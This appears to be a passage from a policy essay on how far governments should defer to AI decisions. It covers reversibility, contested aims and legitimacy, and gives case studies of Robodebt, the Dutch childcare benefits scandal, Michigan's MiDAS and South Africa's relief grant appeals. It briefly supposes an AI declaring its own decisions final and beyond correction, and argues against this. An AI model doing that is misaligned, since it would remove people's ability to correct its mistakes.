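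A harder problem is that people who judge worse than the AI will sometimes reverse rules that were right. Suppose reviewers examine the AI's 100 rules and reverse both bad ones after a year, which saves 18 rule-years of harm. Suppose also that each mistaken reversal of a sound rule harms people for a year before the reviewers restore the rule. The review is then worthwhile if they wrongly reverse fewer than 18 of the 98 sound rules, or about 18 per cent. If they catch only one of the two bad rules, they save nine rule-years, and the limit falls to about 9 per cent.

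Reviewers can therefore be much less accurate than the AI and still do good, though careless ones would do harm. They can also see what the rule did, which the AI could not when it made the rule, just as the person wearing the shoe in Dewey's example knows where it pinches.

### The value of a way back

Economists worked out in the 1970s why people should be especially careful with choices they cannot undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the loss of natural environments to development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

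Imagine a ministry that is thinking of handing a service to an AI. It expects a gain of 10 in the first year. In the second year it will either gain 30 or lose 50, with equal probability, and it will find out which when that year begins. If it cannot go back, the expected value of the choice is

10 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 50 = 0

If it can cancel the system free of charge, it will do so when it learns that a loss is coming:

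10 + ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 25

The ministry should therefore be willing to pay up to 25 to be able to switch back, for example by keeping the clerks who know how to run the service.

Part of that value comes from learning. A ministry that could cancel but learned nothing would expect to lose 10 in the second year, so it would always cancel and keep only the 10 it gained in the first. Learning adds the other 15. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that being able to postpone a decision is valuable only to someone who will learn more, and that the information is valuable only to someone who can still act on it.

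If the ministry can't reverse its decision to adopt the system, it may do better to wait. It gives up the first year's 10 and then adopts the system only if the news is good, which is worth ½ × 30 = 15. But the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on this idea in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delay gains nothing if people will know no more at the end of it. A ministry can learn much of what it needs to know about an AI system only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this dilemma for dangerous technologies, where people learn both by waiting and by doing, and recommends speed limits that regulators adjust as they learn.

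A pilot is one way to learn about AI without committing to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes piloting from waiting, because a firm that only waits learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot preserves a choice only if the firm has a credible right to walk away. For public bodies, Tran (2026) asks in *Who Can Change Course?* whether there is still an alternative that is technically, contractually and organisationally workable. If a ministry dismisses its clerks in the same month it announces a pilot, it has already committed itself to the AI.

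How much does the way back matter if the AI's judgement is very good? If p is the probability that the second year goes well, the way back saves the ministry 50 in the remaining cases:

value of the way back = 50 × (1 − p)

This is 25 when p is 50 per cent, 5 when p is 90 per cent, and only 0.5 when p is 99 per cent. If keeping the clerks costs 5, the ministry should dismiss them once p passes 90 per cent. So a reliable AI weakens the argument for reversibility, provided the ministry knows how reliable it is. If the ministry believes p is 99 per cent when it is actually 50 per cent, it will dismiss the clerks whenever keeping them costs more than 0.5, even though keeping them is worth 25.

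The value of keeping options open may be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which this kind of option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Delay can also be irreversible, as the OECD chapter notes about climate change. Money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover, but the damage done without it may be permanent too. Similarly, a health service that postpones using an AI that detects cancers early keeps its options open, but some patients die in the meantime because their cancers are found too late.

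### Accurate by whose standard?

Bartlett wants government to be intelligent, reasonable, efficient and effective, but he sets aside the endless debate about what makes a government good, which is a large part of politics. Suppose a hospital's AI orders the waiting list so that operations add as many years of life as possible. It will tend to put a young patient with mild symptoms ahead of an old one in severe pain. If the public thinks pain should count for more, an AI that is better at adding years of life may move the list even further from what people want.

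An AI might also judge better than people what to aim for, but this would be hard to establish, as Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. If people knew for certain which values were right, whoever chose an AI's aims could justify them by showing that they were correct. But reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether questions of value have a single right answer. Supporters of choosing the aims democratically hope to justify the choice by giving everyone affected a say.

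Steingrüber and Baum do not think that a vote settles the matter, and they suggest that some mixture of expert and public judgement may work better than either alone. People sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Condorcet's jury theorem is hard to use in defence of voting for anyone who doubts that there is a correct answer, because the theorem assumes one. A panel of ethics experts could also appeal to the theorem.

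People's aims also shift. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, observes that preferences conflict, depend on context and change, so balancing them is a political problem. People often discover what they think of a policy by living under it and arguing about it. A government could ask its AI to adjust the waiting list to follow public opinion, and that might work for a while, but if the AI acted on a forecast of people's views, the argument might never take place. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recommends using AI's picture of public opinion to help people understand themselves, without making it binding.

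This matters less where almost everyone shares the aim. Few people want flood forecasts to be wrong, so a government can defer to the best forecaster with less worry, though it still has to decide whose fields to flood to save the town.

### Decisions that people cannot examine

Some critics would object to unquestioned rule by AI even if its decisions were excellent. Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both. He compares the danger to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is room. This saves space and time, but workers can no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that government could gradually become dependent on algorithms in the same way as it adopts one useful system after another.

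Danaher thinks citizens should be able to question the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, not merely know that it picks them out. He doubts that human review is enough, because some systems are too complex for any reviewer, and the rest may be understood only by a few experts on whom everyone else must depend. Giving each citizen an AI assistant might not help either. In the human-computer chess teams he discusses, strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. Still, he does not call for a ban on such systems, because the loss of understanding must be weighed against better and possibly fairer results.

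One answer to Danaher is that citizens already depend on experts they do not understand. He accepts this, but sees it as a compromise that people should improve on if they can. Even a reader who cares only about results should worry about opacity, because it hides bad results. Zeynep Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives the example of a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, that used AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Press reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence and did not explain what part the AI played. Nobody outside could tell whether the system was misreading a few students, applying a faulty rule to all of them, or doing exactly what the government wanted.

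Pamuk doubts that publishing the model's workings would help the public much. It would mainly give power to AI experts, who often work for the companies that built the tools. She would rather make officials justify the system as a whole: what it is for, what they told it to optimise, how well it does this, and who gains and loses by it. Citizens can argue about those things without reading any code. This kind of justification helps more with rule errors and aim errors than with case errors, where a person needs to know what happened in one file. But even Ines, who has a stranger's wages on her record, can prove the error without understanding the software, as long as she can see what income the system counted.

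Rost adds an objection that applies even if the AI makes no mistakes. In Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is a kind master who never uses it. By that standard, an AI that always decided well would still dominate the people it governed unless they could effectively contest its decisions.

### What should be hard to change

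A country in which anyone could reopen any decision at any time would be badly run. Each revision upsets people's plans and costs money, because officials have to rewrite software and forms and retrain staff. Pindyck (1990) noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms usually cannot recover what they have invested, which makes them especially sensitive to risk. So a government that wants firms to invest has reason to keep its policies stable and credible.

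When a ministry keeps its options open, other people may face more risk when they commit money. Suppose a builder can spend 100 on flats that will bring in 60 in each of two years if the housing benefit rules stay the same, for a profit of 20. If there is a one-in-three chance that the ministry will change the rules after the first year and wipe out the second year's income, the builder's expected income falls to 60 + ⅔ × 60 = 100. That only covers the cost, so the builder may not build. Ines faces a smaller version of this problem when she signs a two-year lease.

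Other rules are hard to change because the people in power would be tempted to change them for bad reasons. A government facing an election may want to cut interest rates and leave its successor to deal with the inflation, which is why many countries let an independent central bank set rates. Constitutions protect free speech because a majority may want to silence its critics.

These arrangements protect the procedure and the choice of who decides, but decisions can still be corrected, and individual ones may be quite easy to reverse. A central bank can reverse an interest rate decision at its next meeting, and a government can usually leave a contract if it pays compensation. Rost notes that delegation to bodies like central banks works because those who delegate can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back.

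An AI's accuracy is therefore a weak reason to make its decisions hard to change. People's reliance on a decision is a better reason, but it usually justifies notice, a transition period or compensation rather than a permanent rule. The case for lasting protection is strongest for the rights to vote, publish and go to court, because people use them to correct everything else and may be unable to win them back once lost. Irreversible decisions, such as demolishing a neighbourhood, should be hard to make in the first place.

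The AI should not choose which decisions get such protection, because if it wrongly declared one of its own final, nobody would have the authority to correct the mistake. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* makes the related point that people give those in power their authority on conditions, but the conditions would mean little if nobody felt qualified to contradict an adviser they believed to be superintelligent. Leaving the choice to a bare majority is also risky, because a government could entrench its favourite policies by presenting them as the AI's settled judgement. Many constitutions guard against this kind of entrenchment by requiring a larger majority or a second vote after an election.

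For everyday decisions, parliament could adjust how much evidence it takes to overrule the AI. Appeal courts do something similar when they hesitate to overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. An AI with a long, well-tested record might earn the same deference, as long as parliament can withdraw it when the record gets worse.

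## Why did automated benefit systems stay wrong for years?

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan all have independent courts, a free press and governments that can lose elections. In the 2010s, each ran an automated benefit system that led officials to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. The mistakes continued for two to ten years after the first warning signs. The systems applied simple rules and, in the Dutch case, a risk score. None used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

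### A year's wages spread over 26 fortnights

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a new search for people who had under-reported their wages, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that a computer took a person's income for a year from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked the person to prove that the report was right. The department demanded money from anyone who could not do so.

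Suppose that Dan earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$200 a fortnight. The computer calculates:

averaged income = 13 × 2,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 400 a fortnight

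supposed debt = 13 × 400 = 5,200

Dan owes nothing. The averaging has moved half of his wages from the months when he had a job to the months when he didn't. The method works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. An expert who advised the later public inquiry explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

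Dan could clear himself with old payslips, if he still had them. The scheme covered benefits back to the 2010–11 tax year, so in 2016 the department could demand evidence about a single fortnight from more than five years before. The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A minister put the number of victims at 433,000, but the Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put it above 500,000.

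### The rulings that the public never saw

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Its officials raised the need for new legislation throughout January and February 2015, according to the Law Society Journal. But the proposal that ministers approved that March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared.

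By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Human Services paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice when she met them. Her department later handed over the advice but falsely said it concerned a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services resumed it.

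Recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn individual decisions. From 2016, its members began to reject debts based on income averaging. On 8 March 2017, member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the method was unlawful, as a minister recalled in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government could have appealed or changed the policy, but it let the decisions stand and kept averaging other people's incomes.

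A later public inquiry counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging, according to the minister's remarks published by the Department of Social Services. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and they would have become public only if the department had appealed, as The Canberra Times reported. By not appealing, the department kept Carney's reasoning from journalists and from other recipients who could have used it. The department treated an error in the rule as hundreds of unrelated errors in individual cases.

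In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. This was five years after the first legal advice and more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

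### All or nothing in the Netherlands

In the Dutch case, people made more of the decisions. From 2005 the tax office paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents paid the rest. If the tax office found an error, such as a missing signature or a contribution that a parent had not fully paid, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, called this the "all or nothing" approach. A law professor told the inquiry that if parents with a €10,000 allowance could not account for a tenth of their contribution, the tax office could have reclaimed €1,000. Instead it reclaimed all €10,000, which the parents had already spent on childcare. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they ended up with the largest debts.

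Officials used the computer mainly to choose whom to check. A model trained on past applications scored new ones on several dozen indicators, and officials examined the suspicious applications by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and the data protection authority later found its use discriminatory. Officials also acted against whole groups. When they suspected fraud at a childcare agency, they could stop the allowances of all its clients before looking at any individual case. They spoke of an "80/20" approach, assuming that 80 per cent of the parents in such a group were in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this.

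Parents whom the tax office judged malicious or grossly negligent could not get an affordable repayment plan. They had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and officials could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. The office gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A random check later suggested that the label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases, at least by 2020 standards.

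The warnings began early here too. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, recommended a clause that would let officials make exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the benefits office to apply rules mechanically. In 2009 the tax office asked the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, whether it could cancel an allowance entirely. He recommended judging each case individually but called the strict option "arguable", and the tax office chose it.

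It then asked the courts to confirm its choice, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, repeatedly did so. Officials took these rulings as proof that the law allowed nothing milder, and told their minister so in late 2012. Dutch judges thus helped to entrench the error, whereas in Australia judges had found the error and officials ignored them.

Ministers heard about the consequences mostly through individual cases. In late 2014, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the contribution that parents had failed to pay. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the policy, opposed the change, and the proposal lapsed. In March 2017, a senior adviser in the benefits office wrote a memo recommending compensation for parents in one case involving about 300 families. Managers rejected the advice, and parliament did not see the full memo until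 2020. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation, but ministers treated the affair as an isolated incident.

Members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and *RTL Nieuws* kept asking questions. In June 2019 the responsible minister, Menno Snel, accepted that the tax office had treated the parents in that case wrongly. That October the Council of State abandoned its earlier interpretation of the law, and on 25 December the government ended the all-or-nothing approach. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime, so a milder reading had probably been possible all along.

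Reuters reported in early 2021 that the inquiry had counted about 10,000 families. By 2024, the estimate had grown to tens of thousands of parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

### Automatic accusations in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which determined whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. According to claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, the software compared their files with information from employers. If the two seemed to conflict, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. It recorded fraud if no answer arrived in time, so it could not distinguish honest people who missed the message from fraudsters.

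Fraud findings jumped as soon as Michigan switched on its automated unemployment claims system, according to Boing Boing (2016). By August 2015 the system had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, and some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure alone could exaggerate the problem, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But a state review of fraud findings also found 93 per cent of them wrong, according to Michigan Public (2016).

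Appeals did little to expose the fault. The agency's notices were so poor that many people could not appeal in time. The queue for hearings exceeded 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had started to grow before MiDAS. An advocate told FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, that claimants took time off work for hearings, only to have their cases dismissed. Dismissals spared the claimants but produced no ruling about the software.

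FOX 17 ran a series of reports on the false accusations, and in autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. State auditors published their criticism the following year. At the end of 2016, the agency still had not reviewed another 30,000 accusations from the same period.

### Where the correction chains broke

The mistake lasted in all three places for reasons other than being hard to understand. People knew they had not committed fraud, and in Australia and the Netherlands government lawyers had seen the main problem before most of the harm occurred. Publishing the formula would have helped recipients, because dividing a year's income by 26 is simple arithmetic, but the officials in charge already knew the formula.

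Objecting was harder because the three governments had shifted the burden of proof onto people who had little money, few records and sometimes no clear explanation of the charge. Thousands objected anyway, but their objections did not reach anyone able and willing to change the rules. Australian officials disregarded the tribunal's reasoning. Dutch tax officials and the Ministry of Social Affairs each thought the other should fix the problem, and information was lost whenever a new minister took over. Michigan's agency could drop a disputed case without explaining what had gone wrong. Faulty rules have been hard to correct through individual appeals elsewhere too, for example in South Africa's relief grant.

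Each government also benefited financially from its mistake. Australian ministers had adopted Robodebt as a budget measure. The Dutch tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to balance the state budget.

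Besides money, suspicion of fraud was probably a reason these systems stayed wrong. In 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that claimed benefits with fake addresses, and politicians from several parties wanted tough action. When officials expect fraud, complaints are less likely to alert them to errors, because a guilty person would also claim to be innocent.

### Repayment and blame

In 2020 the Australian government cancelled all debts based on averaging and promised to refund what it had collected. It also settled a class action for A$112 million. A new government took office in 2022 and set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which uncovered evidence not considered in the earlier settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as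 Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The scheme was supposed to save money but has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, people were due to receive the money before the end of 2026, seven years after the averaging stopped.

Punishment has been light. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them for prosecution. They had made key admissions during its investigation, and criminal courts cannot use those admissions as evidence. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. He was entitled to rely on his department's advice, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals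 public service corruption*.

The Dutch government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents in the best-known case by Christmas Eve 2019, but other families waited much longer. The government promised these families at least €30,000 each, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Three years later, many parents still lacked effective compensation (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

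Some losses cannot be repaired. In Australia, some people died by suicide. DutchNews.nl's *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price* (2025) reports that Dutch authorities removed between 2,000 and 3,000 children from affected families. A special committee spoke to 35 children and 61 parents and concluded that none of these children would have gone into care if someone had dealt with the consequences earlier. The participants had volunteered, so the finding may not hold for every family.

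Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The agency kept using MiDAS, with staff checking its fraud findings, and later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace it, according to Bridge Michigan.

Australia has tried to improve how errors get corrected, as well as compensate people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on benefits, that senior officials receive those rulings, and that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. It also wanted people to have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and independent experts to have access to the rules behind those decisions.

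There are signs of improvement. In 2024 the new Administrative Review Tribunal asked an advisory council to investigate a different fault in benefit calculations that affected many cases (Administrative Review Tribunal, 2024). In November 2026 the government paused tax office letters about employers' unpaid retirement contributions after critics compared them to Robodebt, a comparison the office rejected (Tse, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*, 2026). But employers may get a minister's attention more easily than benefit claimants do. Only a month earlier, the government had invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful benefit suspensions (Cedar News, *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions*, 2026).

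### Would newer systems be easier to correct?

Newer AI might avoid some of these errors. A language model could read Dan's letter about losing his job and recognize that his annual income does not contradict it. The Dutch rule did so much harm partly because it made no allowance for circumstances. A system that can weigh a whole file might treat a missing signature as minor.

The mistakes that remained could be harder to trace. Systems built on explicit rules generally give the same answer each time, and people can usually explain it, whereas a model that keeps learning may not reproduce its earlier results, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out. Robodebt used one formula that anyone could check by hand. A convincing ruling against that formula applied to everyone with an averaged debt, and the government knew whose debts to cancel. If an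 AI misreads each file in a different way, a ruling on one case does little to settle the next, and officials may have to reopen every file to find out whom to repay. If they have not kept the old version of the model and the documents it read, they may be unable to reconstruct the decisions.

The institutional failures don't depend on the technology. A department can leave a ruling against a language model unpublished as easily as one against an older system, and it can still gain from underpaying people. Having an official review the claims a computer flags helps little if the official also suspects the claimants. Dutch officials checked the selected applications by hand, and many assumed that the parents were lying. US officials who use AI tools on veterans' claims will also need to be able to report mistakes in a way that their managers can't ignore.

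### Corrected in the end, or corrected too late?

All three governments eventually stopped what they were doing because of people who had no power over them. Claimants sued, reporters investigated, auditors published their findings, and Dutch opposition politicians demanded documents. Without independent courts and newspapers, the victims might still be paying. This supports the view that democracies learn from their mistakes.

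Elections did less to correct these systems than Popper's argument would suggest. Australian voters re-elected the government in 2016 and 2019 while Robodebt was running, and Michigan re-elected its governor a year after MiDAS began. By the time Australians voted their government out in 2022, income averaging had been over for more than two years. The change of government still mattered because it led to the inquiry, which led to more compensation. The people who got the rules changed were closer to Pettit's "editors", who challenge particular decisions between elections.

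For many victims, correction came too late to count as a success. A refund in 2020 could not undo years of debt, and no payment can restore the years children spent away from their parents. The delay was avoidable because people in authority had warnings they could have acted on.

The three scandals show that a democracy can take years to correct a fairly simple rule, even after it has been warned. They can't show how quickly democracies usually correct such errors, because a list of known scandals leaves out every mistake that nobody has found.

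| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2014: legal advice questions averaging | 2009: State Advocate recommends individual assessment | October 2013: fraud findings jump at launch |
| Shutdown of the faulty practice | November 2019 | 25 December 2019 | Autumn 2015: agency promises staff checks |
| Time from warning to shutdown | About 5 years | About 10 years | About 2 years |
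| Repayment | Refunds promised in 2020; further compensation due by the end of 2026 | First 280 parents compensated by December 2019; many others still waiting in February 2024 | $20 million settlement in October 2022 |

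## Can individual appeals correct a faulty system?

Robodebt continued for years even though claimants kept winning appeals against it. Governments still point to appeals as the safeguard against automated mistakes. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that in August 2026 a lawyer for the South African government admitted in court that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people from a relief grant, but said they could appeal.

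### What an appeal needs

The law professor Danielle Citron described much of the problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Officials usually have to publish a general rule and invite comments on it, and offer a hearing to a person they apply it to. Programmers can change the rules in a benefits law when they turn it into software, but nobody asks the public to comment on the code, and a hearing deals with one claim rather than with the software. In Colorado, Citron reported, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. She wanted such systems to record the facts and rules behind every decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they had relied on the computer.

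Ines can't challenge a decision she doesn't understand. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, ask agencies to tell people that a computer decided all or part of their case, how it reached the result, and what they would have to present to contest it. A letter telling Ines only that her income has changed would not meet these requirements. If the letter also showed that a transfer of 500 from her own savings account had been counted as income, she could quickly spot the mistake. The US Supreme Court held in 1970 that a benefits hearing must suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". The same standard should apply to the letter.

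Ines then needs time to find her bank statements, and a hearing before the shortfall ruins her. According to Benefits and Work, a website about the benefits system, British claimants wait about eight months for a benefit appeal, and the backlog is well over 100,000 cases. In eight months Ines would lose 1,200, more than a month's rent.

Whoever hears the appeal must be free to depart from the software's result. Landau and colleagues give the example of a law that pays for treatment if it is a "medical necessity". If the software weighs only certain factors, a patient must be able to raise others, because the software is only someone's attempt to apply the legal standard. A tribunal that could check only whether the system had followed its instructions would have to reject Ines's appeal. If she wins, she needs the missing money, and the calculation must be corrected so that she doesn't receive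 150 again next month.

### Building a system that people can challenge

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and get a ruling on its merits. Contestability by design means planning for such challenges before building the system, starting with the choice of whether to automate at all.

Landau and colleagues want agencies to be able to reproduce any decision, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges it months later. An agency therefore has to keep each version of its model, including the parameters learned in training, and a record of which version handled which case. This is easy for a formula like Robodebt's. For a language model, the agency would also have to store the instructions, the settings and the exact documents the model processed. Reproducing a decision lets investigators see how it came about, but someone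 still has to review the facts afresh, because a faulty system can reproduce its mistakes.

The recommendations also call for agencies to test the appeal process on real cases, with people from the communities that will use it. Where a decision could harm someone, designers should choose a technique that the person or an adviser can understand, which may rule out some kinds of AI. Contractors should not be able to block a challenge by calling their software a trade secret. Once the system is running, the agency should track how many people challenge its decisions and why, and remain able to stop using it.

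Landau and colleagues drew up this list after a two-day workshop with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. The list is based on experience and legal principle rather than tests, so it does not show how many more mistakes a system built this way would correct.

### How many mistakes appeals reach

Even a well-designed appeal helps only the people who use it. Imagine that the housing system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which makes 5,000 errors. Of the people affected, 40 per cent notice, 30 per cent of those who notice appeal, and 60 per cent of the appeals succeed:

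corrected errors = 5,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 360

Suppose a system makes 5,000 errors, each affecting one person. If 2,000 people notice, 600 appeal and 360 win, the other 4,640 errors, or about 93 per cent, remain. These rates are illustrative, although British claimants also won 60 per cent of their benefit appeals in early 2026, as Benefits and Work reports.

| Step | Rate now | Errors corrected if the rate rises by 10 points | Errors corrected if the rate reaches 100% |
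|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | 40% | 450 | 900 |
| Appealing | 30% | 480 | 1,200 |
| Winning | 60% | 420 | 600 |

Because the rates multiply, raising one of them by ten percentage points helps most at the weakest step, which here is the decision to appeal. A flawless tribunal would still leave 4,400 errors in place. A ministry with money for one improvement should therefore first ask why 1,400 people who knew something was wrong didn't appeal. They may have needed a simpler form, free advice, or a promise that the old payments would continue during the appeal. A cheaper improvement at another step could still be the better choice. Printing the counted income on every letter would cost almost nothing, and if it raised the share who notice from 40 to 60 per cent, the number of errors corrected would rise to 540. Preventing errors may be better still. Tests that removed one error in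 ten before launch would spare 500 people, more than the appeal process now helps.

An appeal rate of only 0.6 per cent is weak evidence that the same system is accurate, though a minister could cite it in the system's defence. The rate would be the same if the system got 1 per cent of decisions wrong and 60 per cent of the people affected appealed, or if it got 20 per cent wrong and only 3 per cent appealed. People may decide not to appeal because the decision is right, but also because they don't understand it, can't spare the time or expect to lose.

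To tell these explanations apart, someone has to recheck decisions that nobody challenged. If auditors picked 1,000 decisions at random and found 50 wrong, they could be fairly confident that the true error rate was between about 3.5 and 6.5 per cent. Landau and colleagues reasonably treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of a flawed system, but a system that draws few challenges may also be flawed.

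### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which paid R350 a month to unemployed adults during the pandemic. It now pays R370 to about 8 million people, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

People apply online, and computers check their details against their bank accounts and government records on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population. This is simple matching rather than advanced AI. If more than R624 reaches an applicant's account in a month, the system refuses the application, whatever the money was for. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that the money could be a loan, or cash the applicant is holding for someone else. Ines's savings would cause the same problem.

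More than 16 million people benefited from the grant at first. In April 2022, new regulations made online applications compulsory, cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month and let the bank check override the other records. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April, according to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, while the share approved stayed at about 69 per cent, so the drop came mainly from people who did not apply under the new rules rather than from the automated checks. Those people had no decision to appeal against. A lawsuit by the Black Sash, a civil society organisation, led the government to raise the limit to R624 that August.

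Applicants whom the system refused could appeal online within 90 days. But under Acts Online's *Regulations relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress*, they could not submit evidence they had not provided with the application, and the tribunal reassessed the refusal using the information it already had. The application form allowed only answers to its set questions, so someone who lost the grant because relatives had sent R700 for a funeral could not show the tribunal what the money was for.

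In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group. The government's lawyers had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Twala removed the ban on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from "may not submit". He also ruled that only regular payments count as income, and he declared the database checks, the bank checks and the online-only application unconstitutional. He did not think a wider appeal would be enough, because applicants would wait too long for it.

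The government appealed. In March 2026, the Institute for Economic Justice's *Draft amendments to the Social Relief of Distress grant regulations* (2026) still listed the ban on new evidence among the scheme's faults. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August, and Damons reported on 25 November that the court had not yet given its judgment.

At the hearing, the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, argued that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33 per cent of applicants. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that he also put appeals at a million a month and refusals at 99 per cent, which he called a "massive red flag". The error rate is uncertain. The judgment mentions a similar estimate from 2021, of 35 per cent, but researchers inferred it from the age of the unemployment data and how quickly people change jobs, not from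 a count of wrong refusals. The refusal rate has better support. The department's own figures, reported by The Citizen in 2024, show that about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in a year succeeded, or 1.1 per cent.

A department official told the newspaper that better checks were detecting people who did not qualify. The refusal rate doesn't show who is right, because a tribunal that rechecks the same records will uphold nearly every refusal, even if the records are wrong. In Ireland, 12,654 of the 24,267 welfare appeals decided in 2022 succeeded at least in part, according to the Offaly Independent's *Over half of people successful in appeals*. A third of all appeals ended with the department revising its own decision, mostly because the appellant had supplied extra information. Irish benefits and claimants differ too much from South Africa's for these figures to measure South Africa's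 errors, but they suggest that a ban on new evidence could hide many mistakes.

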